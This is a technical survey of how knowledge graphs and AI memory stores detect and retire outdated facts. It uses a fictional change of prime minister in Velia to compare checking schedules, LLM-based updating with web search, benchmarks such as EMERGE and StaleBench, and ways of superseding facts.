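| A dead holder | A date of death but no end date for the term | Nobody ever entered the end date of a term in the 1800s |
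| An expired term | A start date further back than the legal length of a term | The holder won re-election and the statement covers both terms |
| Entries that disagree | Velia's entry names Okoro, but Silva's own entry still has her in office | An acting holder appears in only one of the entries |

Waiting briefly before raising the alarm prevents many of the false alarms that half-finished edits cause. Offices with joint holders, such as San Marino's captains regent, need an exemption.

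These checks are all poor at finding changes that everyone has missed. Between 14 and 20 March, the graph is wrong but consistent, because Velia's entry has one prime minister, who is alive and within her term, and Silva's own entry matches it. A contradiction appears only when somebody has updated part of the record, so consistency checks are good at finding unfinished updates.

The definition of a contradiction also affects which facts are flagged. *Deep Outdated Fact Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (2024) calls a fact outdated when a different, newer relation connects the same two entities. This definition would catch a graph that lists Silva as both "prime minister of" and "former prime minister of" Velia, but it would miss one that lists both Silva and Okoro as prime minister, because those triples connect different pairs of entities.

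General quality checks can also miss stale facts. In *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) proposed automatically flagging problematic statements for editors, using indicators of low quality based on revision history and deprecation. But under Wikidata's rules, editors should neither delete nor deprecate a fact that has simply expired, so a record of past deletions and deprecations contains few such facts.

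### How often to check

Some changes give no usable sign, so a system also needs regular checks. Suppose that changes to a fact arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and that the system checks it *f* times a year at equal intervals. Just after a check, the fact is current. The probability that it is still current *t* years later is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval between checks, which lasts 1/*f* years, gives the share of time for which the fact is current:

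share current = (1 − e^(−λ/f)) / (λ/f)

Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived this formula for search engines that keep copies of web pages. An office with an average tenure of four years has λ = 0.25, which gives:

| Checks | Share of time current | Stale days per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.885 | 42 |
| Quarterly | 0.969 | 11 |
| Monthly | 0.990 | 4 |
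| Weekly | 0.998 | 1 |

When checks are much more frequent than changes, the stale share is roughly λ/(2*f*), so doubling the number of checks halves the stale time. Spacing the checks evenly also helps. If the same number of checks happen at random times, the up-to-date share is 1/(1 + λ/*f*), which is only 0.80 for one check a year. A system that rechecks a fact only when a user asks about it is closer to this case. Both formulas assume that a check always finds the right answer, but no check of the newspapers on 15 March could have found Okoro.

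In a country with fixed four-year terms, the head of government is very unlikely to change in most months and quite likely to change in one particular month. Yearly checks on an arbitrary date still work about as well as they would if changes came at random. If the office changed hands exactly every four years, the fact would be stale for an average of half a year in every four, so it would be current 0.875 of the time, almost the same as in the table. A single check one week after each scheduled handover would leave it stale for only seven days in four years, or 0.5% of the time. That is less than with monthly checks of an office that changes at random. Resignations and deaths still happen without notice, so the regular checks have to continue between handovers.

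Elections also change many offices at once. Velia's ministers might all leave in the same week, and a graph whose accuracy is good on average over the year could then have the whole cabinet wrong for a month. The assumption that changes arrive at random fails for other facts too. Shrinivasan and Razniewski note that footballers often change teams every year early in their careers and every three or four years later on, so the chance of a move depends on the time since the last one. Statistics such as life expectancy come out once a year, so a system can check them after publication.

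With a limited number of checks, a designer has to divide them among facts that change at different speeds. Checking each fact in proportion to its rate of change seems sensible, but it can be disastrous. Take two facts about Velia, its prime minister (λ = 0.25) and its currency's exchange rate, which changes about once a day (λ = 365). With four checks a year in total, the formula gives:

| How the checks are divided | Prime minister current | Exchange rate current | Average |
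|---|---|---|---|
| Equally, two each | 0.940 | 0.005 | 0.473 |
| In proportion to rate of change | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| All four on the prime minister | 0.969 | 0 | 0.485 |

Under the proportional schedule, the system would check who is prime minister once every 365 years. Its checks of the exchange rate would achieve almost nothing, because the figure is out of date again the next day.

*Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling* (Azar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2018) reports Cho and Garcia-Molina's general result that, when all items matter equally, the schedule with the highest average freshness gives fewer checks to items that change too often. This schedule checks items neither equally often nor in proportion to how often they change. A graph should probably not store items that change too often. It can instead link to a live source, for example for exchange rates. In Gader and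 Algergawy's sample, all 50 national football team rankings were outdated.

Facts don't matter equally, of course, and more people ask about a prime minister than about a village mayor. Azar and colleagues found a fast way to include this. If *w* is the importance of a fact, such as how often users ask for it, the best number of checks a year at random moments is:

*f* = √(*w*λ/*c*) − λ

The constant *c* is set so that the checks add up to the available total. A fact gets no checks if its importance divided by its rate of change is *c* or less. Because of the square root, importance has less effect than one might expect. Suppose a mayor and a prime minister both have an average tenure of four years, but users ask about the prime minister a hundred times as often. If the mayor gets one check a year, the prime minister gets about twelve. Azar and colleagues also turn these rates into a regular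 schedule, which reached 99% of the best possible result in their experiments. Their test data were artificial, with known rates of change, but maintainers of a real graph must estimate those rates from a history in which most edits aren't real changes.

### Checking facts by web search

Each check needs somebody or something to find the current value. Gader and Algergawy's AutoVU-KG uses a language model with web search, and works in four steps:

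1. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, sorts relations into static ones, such as "born in", and dynamic ones, such as "plays for". It sees a definition and a few examples, and it judges only the relation.
2. For each fact with a dynamic relation, the software writes a question such as "Who is the current governor of the National Bank of Velia?" and runs a web search. It collects up to ten results with their titles, dates and a summary of the text.
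3. A language model reads the results, names the current holder and rates its own confidence as high, medium or low.
4. If the confidence is high, the software looks for the name in the graph, allowing for small differences in spelling, and replaces the old triple. Otherwise it sends the case to a person.

Gader and Algergawy applied the first step to HumanWiki, a graph of facts about people drawn from Wikidata. The model labelled 145 of the graph's 221 relations as dynamic, which reduced the facts to check to 47.8% of the total. Gader and Algergawy don't report how many of the labels were right. Wrongly labelling a relation as static is a serious mistake, because the system then never checks the facts that use it.

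They tested the later steps on the chief executives, central bank governors and leaders of international organisations described above. One person judged every answer against reliable websites. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with web search:

| Model | Chief executives | Bank governors | Leaders of international organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.7 → 86.7 | 52.2 → 95.7 | 18.9 → 70.1 |
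| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 43.8 → 92.6 | 52.2 → 95.5 | 27.4 → 72.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9 → 91.1 | 60.9 → 100 | 21.5 → 73.4 |

Search made far more difference than the choice of model. Without search, the models did about as badly as the outdated graph, or worse. All three models are well behind current ones, which would probably make fewer mistakes in reading the search results. But even a better model can't make up for a lack of information on the web about who heads a small organisation.

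The share of stale facts that the system corrected matters more for repairing a graph. With search, the models corrected all the outdated entries for bank governors, 82% to 90% of those for chief executives, and 59% to 65% of those for leaders of international organisations. Checking can also replace correct facts with wrong ones. Judging by its scores, GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong name for about one in eight of the international organisation leaders whom Wikidata had listed correctly.

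The confidence rating, which is meant to catch such errors before they reach the graph, worked badly. GPT-4o-mini gave 90.7% of its wrong answers about international organisations with high confidence. These made up about 24% of all its answers in that group, and the system would have accepted them without human review. Llama 3.1 was slightly less accurate but much more cautious, and only about 8% of its answers were both wrong and highly confident. It would therefore have been the safer choice for a system that edits automatically. Gader and Algergawy suggest that GPT-4o-mini was overconfident because it relied on one or a few sources, while the other two models had around ten and could detect disagreements between them.

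Many of the difficult cases involved identifying the organisation. A search for the chief executive of Ada, a motor company, also returned pages about the American Diabetes Association. OL Group had become Eagle Football Group, so the name in the graph no longer matched the name in the news. For LISI, a French manufacturer, the search results named the heads of its aerospace and automotive divisions as well as the head of the whole group. The DeepSeek model distinguished between them and gave the correct answer.

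The cost is low enough for regular use. The search service for the two open models charged $1 per 1,000 queries, not counting the cost of running the models, while GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's search tool cost about $30 per 1,000. Kosarszky counted roughly 603,000 politicians in Wikidata in 2020, so one query for each would cost about $600 for search with the open models or $18,000 with GPT-4o-mini. At 2.5 seconds per answer, one copy of Llama 3.1 would finish in about seventeen days.

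The published update procedure also has a gap. It replaces the old triple if the new officeholder is already in the graph, but otherwise it only creates an entry for the new person. If Ben Okoro had been new to the graph, a successful check on 16 March would have added him but left Silva listed as prime minister.

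## Turning text into edits to the graph

AutoVU-KG starts with a stored fact and searches the web for its current value. For many updates, a system has to start with a new text and find the stored facts it affects. Suppose the newspaper of 16 March includes this sentence: "Ben Okoro took office as prime minister of Velia on Saturday, succeeding Ana Silva, who stays on as leader of the Civic Union."

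Ordinary information extraction finds two true triples in this sentence, (Velia, head of government, Ben Okoro) and (Civic Union, chairperson, Ana Silva). Because it doesn't check the graph, it can't detect that the second triple is already there. It also can't propose the most urgent edit, ending Silva's term, because that isn't a new triple.

### Five operations

EMERGE, the benchmark by Zaporojets and colleagues, defines the task as choosing among five operations. Each operation depends on both the text and the snapshot of the graph that the text is meant to update.

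| Operation | When it applies | Edit for the newspaper's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The text supports a triple that the graph already has. | Keep (Civic Union, chairperson, Ana Silva). |
| Add | The triple is new, and both entities have entries. | Add (Velia, head of government, Ben Okoro), if Okoro has an entry. |
| Create and add | The triple is new, and at least one entity has no entry. | Create an entry for Okoro, then add the same triple. |
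| Infer | The triple links a new entity in the text to an existing one that the text doesn't mention. | Add (Ben Okoro, instance of, human). |
| Deprecate | The text shows that a triple no longer holds. | Mark (Velia, head of government, Ana Silva) as expired, along with the matching triple in Silva's own entry. |

The conditions are exact enough for a program to check. If M(*d*) is the set of entities that passage *d* mentions, an addition (*s*, *p*, *o*) must be absent from T_t, and *s* and *o* must both be in V_t and M(*d*). For an inferred link, one of *s* and *o* is in M(*d*) but not V_t, and the other is in V_t but not M(*d*). Because T_t and V_t change over time, the same sentence can require different edits on different days. Software that reads it on 21 March, after the editor's update, only has to confirm that Okoro is prime minister.

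Even inferred links that seem trivial affect query results. A query for all the people in the graph will miss Okoro until his entry identifies him as human. But an inferred link can also claim more than the text supports. In one of the benchmark's examples, a language model judged which triples followed from a sentence about an architect who graduated from Columbia University. It accepted that he was human and an architect, but not that he was an American citizen.

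### How the benchmark pairs passages with edits

Zaporojets and colleagues used the complete edit histories of Wikidata and the English Wikipedia. They compared Wikidata on 1 January of each year from 2019 to 2025 with its state one to five weeks later. They collected the passages that editors had added to Wikipedia in the same weeks and matched them to triples through their hyperlinks, which show which entity a name refers to. This produced 233,000 passages and 1.19 million operations. About 610,000 of the operations are confirmations, and only 9,700 are deprecations.

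A passage can link to both entities in a triple without supporting the edit, so the language model Llama 3.1 405B checked every pair of passage and edit. The pairs it flagged as unsupported don't count towards the scores. For deprecations, it judged that the passage supported the edit in only 46% of cases in the full dataset.

Two of the researchers made the same judgement by hand for 500 pairs, 100 for each operation. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.79 with each other, and 0.77 and 0.74 with the model. On deprecations, it was 0.77 with each other but only 0.68 and 0.61 with the model, so some of the deprecations that the benchmark requires are debatable.

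The test set has 3,500 passages, 500 for each snapshot, with 23,107 operations. A random sample would contain only a handful of deprecations, so the team added more, for a total of 1,628. These concern only 681 distinct triples, because many passages mention the same event. One passage, about the Pence family's pet rabbit, calls Mike Pence the "former Vice President", from which a system should infer that his term has ended.

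### The right meaning and the right edit

A system can extract the right fact from a text and still fail to produce a usable edit. Given a text about "Shafique Ahmed Siddique", GPT-5.1 correctly extracted that he was married to Sheikh Rehana. Wikidata lists him as "Shafiq Ahmed Siddiq". A reader can easily tell that this is the same man, but an edit must include the identifier of his entry, and software that fails to find it may create a duplicate entry.

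The benchmark therefore scores systems in two ways. The first compares meaning by turning each triple into a vector, and counts a required triple as found if the system produced one with a similarity of at least 0.9. The second is stricter and counts only edits in which the identifiers of the subject, relation and object all match. It can't cover operations that create an entity, since a new entity has no identifier yet.

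Zaporojets and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 both with and without access to the graph. For the version with access, a retriever picked the entities and relations that best matched the passage, collected the triples that connected them, and put the 32 highest-ranked triples in the prompt. In two further versions, the researchers supplied the correct triples themselves. The table shows the share of required deprecations that each version found:

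| What GPT-5.1 saw besides the passage | Close in meaning | Exact edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the graph | 34.8% | Not possible |
| 32 retrieved triples | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| 32 retrieved triples mixed with the correct ones | 18.7% | 18.5% |
| The correct triples only | 37.4% | 37.6% |

(Some exact scores are slightly higher because they leave out the 9% of deprecations whose triple wasn't in the snapshot.)

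Retrieval here misses some correct triples and returns irrelevant ones. Adding the correct triples to the retrieved ones raised the score by only 6 points, so missing triples are just part of the problem. Removing the irrelevant triples doubled the score, which suggests that they distract the model even when the correct triple is also retrieved.

Even with a clean list, the model missed more than 60% of the deprecations. Where the label is correct, the error lies in interpreting the passage, because the model was given the triple and still didn't identify it as outdated. Often the evidence is indirect. One passage from January 2021 calls Joe Biden president, says that he defeated Donald Trump, and then discusses the Paris Agreement. It requires three deprecations: Trump's position in his own entry, and Trump as both head of state and head of government in the entry for the United States.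 Without access to the graph, GPT-5.1 produced only the first. To find the other two, a system needs the information that Wikidata records the same presidency in three places.

The first row of the table shows that the model often did notice that something had ended. The model also depended heavily on five worked examples in its prompt. Without them, its score fell from 34.8% to about 1%. Stronger models released since GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 would probably judge more passages correctly, but they would still miss any triple that the retriever left out, unless they could search the graph themselves.

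Additions were hard too. GPT-5.1 produced the exact edit for 12.7% of them when given retrieved context, and for 39.4% when given the correct entities and relations. ReLiK, a much smaller model trained for extraction, reached 15.3%. Scores generally fell as the graph went from one week to five weeks out of date. They also dipped for the 2021 snapshot, when the attack on the US Capitol led editors to use relations that are rare in Wikidata, such as "has cause" and "target". Unusual events such as a coup are therefore probably harder to record than routine ones such as an orderly handover of power.

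These percentages measure only recall, the share of required edits that a system produced. Zaporojets and colleagues chose recall because an edit missing from their list may still be correct. But a system that retired every triple it saw would score very well on recall, and the scores don't show how many valid facts GPT-5.1 would have retired by mistake.

The list of required edits also depends on when Wikidata's editors acted. If Wikipedia reported Okoro's appointment in March and nobody updated Wikidata until May, the passage and the edit would fall in different windows, and a system that retired Silva's triple in March would get no credit. Some listed deprecations may not reflect changes in the world, because the benchmark includes triples that editors removed as well as those they gave an end date. An editor may remove a statement because it was false, and Vandák and Anjomshoaa found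 the reasons for such changes difficult to classify. The benchmark also doesn't test dates, so a system can score full marks on the handover without working out that "Saturday" means 14 March.

### Apple's production system

Apple has run a system for the same general purpose since May 2025, with far better figures. Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues (2025), in *ODKE+*, describe five stages, which would handle the news from Velia as follows:

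1. The initiator watches for new and recently edited web pages, mainly on Wikipedia. When somebody edits the article on Velia, it schedules Velia's facts for rechecking.
2. The retriever fetches the article from a stored copy of the web.
3. The extractors read it. Hand-written rules handle infoboxes, and a language model handles other text. The model's prompt lists the relations that suit a country, with their qualifiers and units.
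4. The grounder, a second and lighter language model, receives the text and one extracted triple and answers whether the text supports it. Triples that get a "no" go no further.
5. The corroborator converts values to a standard form, merges duplicates and ranks competing values, for example by how many sources give them.

The system then adds the accepted triples to the graph. A fact from Wikipedia is easy to attach to the right entry, because the page address identifies its subject. For other web pages, the system uses a machine-learning model to match the entity to an existing entry, and creates a new one if there is no match.

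Wikidata lags Wikipedia by an average of 69 days, so Wikipedia edits are a sensible trigger for updating a graph. Khorshidi and colleagues report that facts now reach Apple's graph about 50 days earlier than through its older process. Most updates take less than two hours in streaming mode, which is used for the entities of greatest interest.

The system has processed more than nine million Wikipedia pages and added 19 million facts, covering 195 relations. Of the triples that came straight from the language model, 91% were correct, and after ranking, 98.8% were. Every week, a team checks about 2,000 randomly chosen triples. At least 95% must be correct for the system to stay in production, and it has met that standard since launch.

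Such a sample measures the overall error rate to within about half a percentage point, but it finds few of the individual errors. At 98.8% precision, about 230,000 of the 19 million facts are wrong, and a weekly audit would find around 24 of them. If one fact in 10,000 concerned a head of government, most weekly samples wouldn't include any such facts, so the system could get all of them wrong and still pass the audit.

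### Why 98.8% and 12.5% are compatible

Apple's figure is precision, the share of the facts written to the graph that are correct, while EMERGE's is recall, the share of the needed edits that a system makes. Suppose 1,000 offices change hands and a system retires 125 of the former holders, all correctly. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 12.5%. Khorshidi and colleagues don't report recall or any figure for retired facts, so their results don't show how many former officeholders are still listed as current in Apple's graph.

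The tasks also differ in difficulty. Apple's system usually reads an entity's own page, where an infobox may directly state a fact such as the prime minister's name, and it can discard anything doubtful. EMERGE requires specific edits from a single passage, which may be about any of a wide range of subjects.

A system can mark facts as outdated with high precision when the text states the change explicitly. *DIAL-KG* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an updating system on 1,515 entries from the release logs of Kubernetes, a program for managing large computer systems, in which developers state plainly when they have withdrawn a feature. A language model first decides whether an entry states a fact or reports a change, looking for words such as "deprecated", "removed" and "replaced". The system then finds the outdated fact and marks it as deprecated without deleting it. Another language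 model, acting as judge, rated more than 98% of these deprecations as justified. Here too, there is no figure for the outdated facts that the system missed, and newspapers rarely report a handover as explicitly as release logs report a withdrawn feature.

In the same experiment, deprecating the right facts depended heavily on recognising entities. When Bao and colleagues switched off the step that matches names across documents, deprecation precision fell from 98.5% to 32.2%, because the system could no longer find the right old fact. In Velia, the end date could be added to a duplicate entry for "A. Silva", leaving Ana Silva listed as still in office.

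### When the source is wrong

In July 2018, Apple's Siri told a user that the comics writer Stan Lee had died on 2 July, though he was still alive. Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* traced the error to a Wikidata user who had entered a false date of death. A check like Apple's grounder wouldn't have caught this, since it tests whether the source supports the triple, and the source did.

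Such checks can also let through facts that are no longer true. EMERGE instructs its human annotators to count (Barack Obama, president of, United States) as supported by a sentence saying he served from 2009 to 2017. By that standard, an article on Silva's former government would support a triple that names her as prime minister. The system has to extract the end date too, or check separately whether the fact is current.

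Checking against the source may achieve little even for ordinary extraction errors. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to extract triples from 100 scientific documents and compared ways of deciding which to accept. Accepting nearly everything gave an F1 score of 0.106, and adding a check against the source text gave 0.107. Having a language model review each triple raised the score to 0.143. Using several specialised reviewers, which also saw the related part of the graph, raised it to 0.156. The scores are low partly because a triple had to match the benchmark's annotations exactly. Apple had better results with its source check, which reduced invented extractions by 35%.

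Looking for evidence elsewhere gives better protection against a false source. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) checks a triple against up to 20 related triples or paths from Wikidata and five snippets from a web search. The search would have helped in the Stan Lee case, since the user who heard Siri's answer looked for news of his death and found none. The related triples would help less in the Velia example, because on 16 March the graph still describes Silva as prime minister in both her entry and Velia's, which counts against the true report. Web pages can also mislead if they all copied the same mistake from Wikipedia.

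Waiting before using an edit keeps out some vandalism and has little downside. On 31 May 2018, somebody added "Nazism" to the ideologies on the California Republican Party's Wikipedia page. According to Poynter (2018), an editor removed it within a minute, but Google seems to have copied the page before then and displayed the claim in its search results. A half-hour delay would have prevented this. When Zaporojets and colleagues built their benchmark, they ignored Wikipedia edits that were followed by another edit within 30 minutes. For Wikidata, they kept only changes that lasted at least seven days. That is reasonable for a dataset, but a live system with the same rule would have listed Silva until 27 March.

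Software can instead look for signs of vandalism in each edit. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes how researchers collected examples from Wikidata's edit history in 2015, then trained a detector on 47 features of the content and the user. Wikimedia's detector, ORES, used far fewer features, which its developers chose largely by asking the volunteers who patrol for vandalism. A system that imports from Wikidata could hold back the edits that such a detector flags, though the detector would probably miss honest mistakes by experienced editors.

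### Which edits need a person

Zaporojets and colleagues advise against maintaining graphs without any human supervision, because automatic edits can spread errors from texts into a curated graph. But people can't approve every edit. Apple's system adds 150,000 to 250,000 facts a day in streaming mode. Checking even 150,000 facts at half a minute each would take 1,250 hours, a full day's work for more than 150 people.

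Deprecations are more manageable. In EMERGE, they make up about 1.7% of the operations that change the graph. If Apple's daily additions came with deprecations in the same proportion, reviewing them would take about 21 hours, or a day's work for three people. The true share could be higher, since EMERGE covers only changes that Wikipedia passages mention. Still, checking every deprecation by hand looks feasible, and it would help prevent mistaken ones from removing correct answers that users already rely on.

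Additions can also do serious harm, as the false report of Stan Lee's death did. A sensible policy would have a person review an edit if it reports a death, changes a prominent office, rests on a single source, or involves a name that could belong to more than one entry. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for these rules, because GPT-4o-mini was often confidently wrong in the AutoVU-KG tests. Routine edits, such as a new population figure from a statistics office, can go straight into the graph and be audited at random.

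Bykampadi and colleagues give their reviewers four choices: approve, reject, revise, or escalate for later approval. Their "domain experts" are language models, but the same choices would suit people. The system logs each decision with its reason, so that people can later find out why a fact entered the graph. For the handover in Velia, the reviewer should see the newspaper's sentence next to the new triple and the two triples it would retire. If the request showed only the new triple, the reviewer could approve a correct fact about Okoro while the graph still listed Silva as in office.

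## Recognising and retiring the superseded fact

Suppose a reviewer has approved the triple (Velia, head of government, Ben Okoro). Before adding it, the software must decide whether the triple gives a new value for a fact already in the store, a step known as same-fact detection.

The usual method gives each fact a key made of its subject and relation. Okoro's triple and Silva's both have the key (Velia, head of government) but have different objects, so the new triple replaces the old one. This works only for relations that allow one value at a time. Under the key (Velia, minister), a triple naming a new health minister would replace the one naming the finance minister. A designer can add the portfolio to the key, or let the relation hold many values and retire one only when a text reports that the minister has left.

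Searching for triples with Okoro as the subject won't find Silva's own entry, (Ana Silva, position held, prime minister of Velia), so the software has to match the relation and the object instead. It also needs a record that only one person at a time can be prime minister of Velia, while hundreds can be members of parliament.

Even a matching key doesn't prove that a fact has changed. *MemConflict* (2026), a benchmark for the memories of language-model agents, separates true updates from incompatible claims and from values that are each true under different conditions. If two newspapers name different successors to Silva, at least one is wrong, and the later report isn't necessarily right. If the president chairs Velia's security council in wartime and the prime minister does in peacetime, both statements are true and the graph should keep both.

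### Similarity search finds both versions

Many agent memories store sentences instead of triples and retrieve them by comparing vectors. The question "Who is prime minister of Velia?" names the country and the office but neither politician. So "Ana Silva is prime minister of Velia" and "Ben Okoro is prime minister of Velia" match it about equally well, and small differences in wording decide which ranks first.

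Similarity is no better at detecting the conflict when the new sentence arrives. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared 98 pairs of statements. On a scale where 1 means identical, contradictions had an average similarity to the original statement of 0.81, and restatements had 0.80. A contradiction can change just one word, such as a port number from 8000 to 8080, while a restatement changes several. Even at the best threshold, a third of the pairs the system would have accepted as restatements were something else. The sample is small, but the overlap is wide enough to rule out a simple cut-off.

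### Ways to retire a fact

Designers have tried at least six mechanisms. Here is what each does with the news about Okoro:

- Sorting by date leaves both facts in the store. When a question arrives, the system fetches the closest matches and moves the most recent one to the top.
- Overwriting looks up the new fact's key and replaces the stored value. Silva's premiership disappears.
- Invalidation keeps Silva's fact and marks it as ended. Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory product Zep, works this way. A language model extracts entities and links from each message, and the system puts an end date on any stored link that a new one contradicts.
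- Model-decided editing shows a language model the new statement beside the stored memories that most resemble it. In early versions of Mem0, a widely used memory library, the model chose whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. LangMem, from the company LangChain, has the model return the memories to insert or change.
- ERASE edits the neighbours of a new text. It fetches the stored facts closest to the newspaper article, and a language model labels each as supported, unaffected or false. The model then tries to rewrite the false ones into true statements, and finally adds the article's own facts.
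- MemStrata applies a fixed rule. It extracts a triple, converts the subject and relation to a standard form, and looks for a current triple with the same key. If the object differs, it ends the old triple and links it to its successor, without measuring similarity or calling a model.

Some memory systems weaken old facts gradually instead. In *FadeMem* (2026), a contradicted memory loses strength according to how much older it is than the new one, up to a limit. That may suit a person's changing tastes, but not Silva's term as prime minister, which ended on a particular day.

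In *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ERASE on news and conversations. For the news test, crowd workers found 1,149 articles confirming facts that had changed in Wikidata between November 2021 and April 2024. The system read the articles in order and answered multiple-choice questions at five points. The options included every value a fact had held or would hold, so an outdated answer was always available.

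ERASE raised accuracy over ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 percentage points with the model Mixtral-8x7B and by 6 to 10 points with Llama-3-8B, both on news and on conversations that stated every change outright. It also raised the accuracy of Self-RAG, a more advanced retrieval method, from 36.8% to 47.9%. ERASE gave no clear gain in conversations where some changes were only implied, as when Bob changes jobs and nobody mentions that Jane is no longer his colleague.

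ERASE stores each fact with a list of dates on which it was known to be true or false, so a fact marked false stays on record. But a rewritten fact replaces the old entry and starts a new list. If the model rewrites "Ana Silva is prime minister" as "Ben Okoro is prime minister", the record of Silva's term is lost.

Yadav, whose company makes MemStrata, tested it on 90 short software scenarios. Each had two sentences that differed in one value, such as a timeout of 1,800 seconds and then 3,600. A 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly 95% to 100% of the time with MemStrata and 20% to 43% with ordinary retrieval, where it often declined to answer. When it had to answer, the model gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary retrieval and in at most 3% with MemStrata.

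The comparison favours MemStrata because only the order of arrival showed which sentence was newer, and the model using ordinary retrieval was not given that order. The sentences also suited the extractor. The supersession rule fired on about 97% of them, but extraction succeeded on only about 44% of a messier set, which Yadav left out of the results as a flawed test. So the rule works when the software can identify the key, which is often difficult in ordinary prose.

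### What an old version costs

The most detailed test of these mechanisms is *StaleBench* (Murshed, November 2026), which uses 892 Wikidata facts that had one value at a time and changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. The facts cover nine relations, including sports teams, employers, head coaches and heads of government. Murshed used 424 of them to tune the methods and the other 468 to test them. He or she turned each version of a fact into a sentence, added the sentences to the store in date order, and then asked for the current value.

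Plain similarity search put a stale value first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the two closest matches by date raised the share of current first results from 46.4% to 92.5%, which looks like a nearly complete repair. Murshed then gave the top five results to two language models, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters and GLM-4.6, and had them answer the question. The table gives percentages, with the models' accuracy before and after each statement showed its year:

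| Policy | First result current | Old and current versions in top five | Qwen2.5 correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 → 95.9 | 61.1 → 95.7 |
| The same, sorted by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 → 95.7 | 67.7 → 94.4 |
| Overwrite if vectors are similar | 85.9 | 13.7 | 87.4 → 92.9 | 87.2 → 91.5 |
| Overwrite if names match | 97.2 | 0 | 97.9 → 97.9 | 97.4 → 97.0 |
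| Match the question's name, keep everything | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 → 98.3 | 68.4 → 95.7 |
| Match the question's name, overwrite | 98.9 | 0 | 98.3 → 98.3 | 97.9 → 97.2 |

The last two policies returned the same first statement for all 468 questions, so measuring only the first result would not have distinguished them. They differed only in the other four results, which included old versions under one policy but not the other. Without dates, including the old versions lowered Qwen2.5's score by 65.6 points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5 points.

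Sorting by date made Qwen2.5 perform worse than it did with no repair. The prompt listed the best match first, which often put the old version last, closest to the question, and Qwen2.5 tended to follow the last statement. Murshed checked this with hand-built prompts. Qwen2.5 was right 99.1% of the time when given only the current statement, 85.0% when an old statement came before it, and 31.4% when the old statement came after it. GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to the order, but a single old statement still lowered its accuracy by at least 35 points.

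Showing the years removed the gap between the last two policies for Qwen2.5 and reduced it to 1.5 points for GLM-4.6. Even plain similarity search then led to about 96% correct answers, so a developer who has reliable dates should put them in the prompt before building anything more complex. But the facts had only 2.1 values on average, so the current one nearly always fitted into the top five, and an office with thirty past holders would be harder. For the 45 test facts with three or more versions, sorting by date put the current value first only 53% of the time, because the two closest matches could both be old.

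### Short names

Matching names worked well because every sentence gave the subject's full name. News articles and conversations often give it once and then use a shorter form, so Murshed repeated the test with later mentions such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The questions still used full names. The table shows how often the first result was current:

| How the system recognises the same fact | Full names | Short names |
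|---|---|---|
| Similar vectors | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Names with similar spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of aliases | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Similar spelling, applied to the question too | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| List of aliases, applied to the question too | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Perfect recognition of stored facts | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Even with perfect recognition, the score fell to 82.7%, because the system still searched by similarity, and a question about Marcelo Ebrard doesn't closely resemble a sentence about "Ebrard". Resolving the name in the question as well avoids that search. The systems Murshed tested resolve names only when they store a fact, although the same matcher could handle questions with almost no extra computation.

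These scores are optimistic because the spelling matcher chose from a list of exactly the subjects in the test. When Murshed enlarged the list to 2,995 names, the matcher's shortfall from perfect recognition grew from 11.3 to 28.6 points. Spelling also fails on nicknames, such as "VR46" for the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. Wikidata has many such aliases, and a knowledge graph already has an identifier for each entity, so a graph starts with much of the information that a store of bare sentences lacks.

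A language model was a poor substitute for the list of subjects. Murshed showed GLM-4.6 each new statement with the four closest stored ones and asked which, if any, described the same fact. The first result was then current for 84.6% of questions with full names and 45.9% with short ones. Most of the model's errors came from treating versions of one fact as separate, which left the old version in place. It rarely confused two different facts. Unlike the name matchers, it had no list of subjects, and Murshed tried only one prompt, so better results are likely with more help.

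### Overwriting, marking and late reports

Murshed also compared overwriting with invalidation, using the same recognition method for both. When recognition was reliable, the first result was current equally often with either approach (97.2% of the time with the alias list). Invalidation kept all 995 statements, while overwriting kept 467.

Overwriting and invalidation failed differently when recognition was unreliable. The system that relied on similar vectors overwrote a stored statement 482 times, and in 73 of those cases it replaced a different fact from the one being updated. As a result, 26 facts had no surviving version. With the same recognition, invalidation scored slightly lower than overwriting, 82.1% against 85.9%, because a wrongly marked fact drops down the results. But an editor can remove a wrong mark, while an overwritten fact can be recovered only if there is another copy.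 The extra storage is therefore worthwhile for a graph that has to answer questions about the past.

Both methods can go wrong when reports arrive late. Suppose an archive sends the graph a February article on 22 March that calls Silva prime minister. A system that treats the latest arrival as current would record Silva as prime minister again. Murshed reversed the arrival order of the last two versions of some facts. Overwriting by name fell from 97.2% to 87.5% when a tenth of the facts were affected, and to 48.6% when half were. For the affected facts, the prompt contained only the outdated statement, with no contradiction that might have alerted the reading model.

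Replacing a value only if the new one had a later date kept the score at 97.2%, but the score fell to 48.8% when Murshed shuffled the dates instead. A graph should therefore compare the dates on which facts began to hold, and send undated reports for review. The February article would then confirm part of Silva's term without changing Okoro's.

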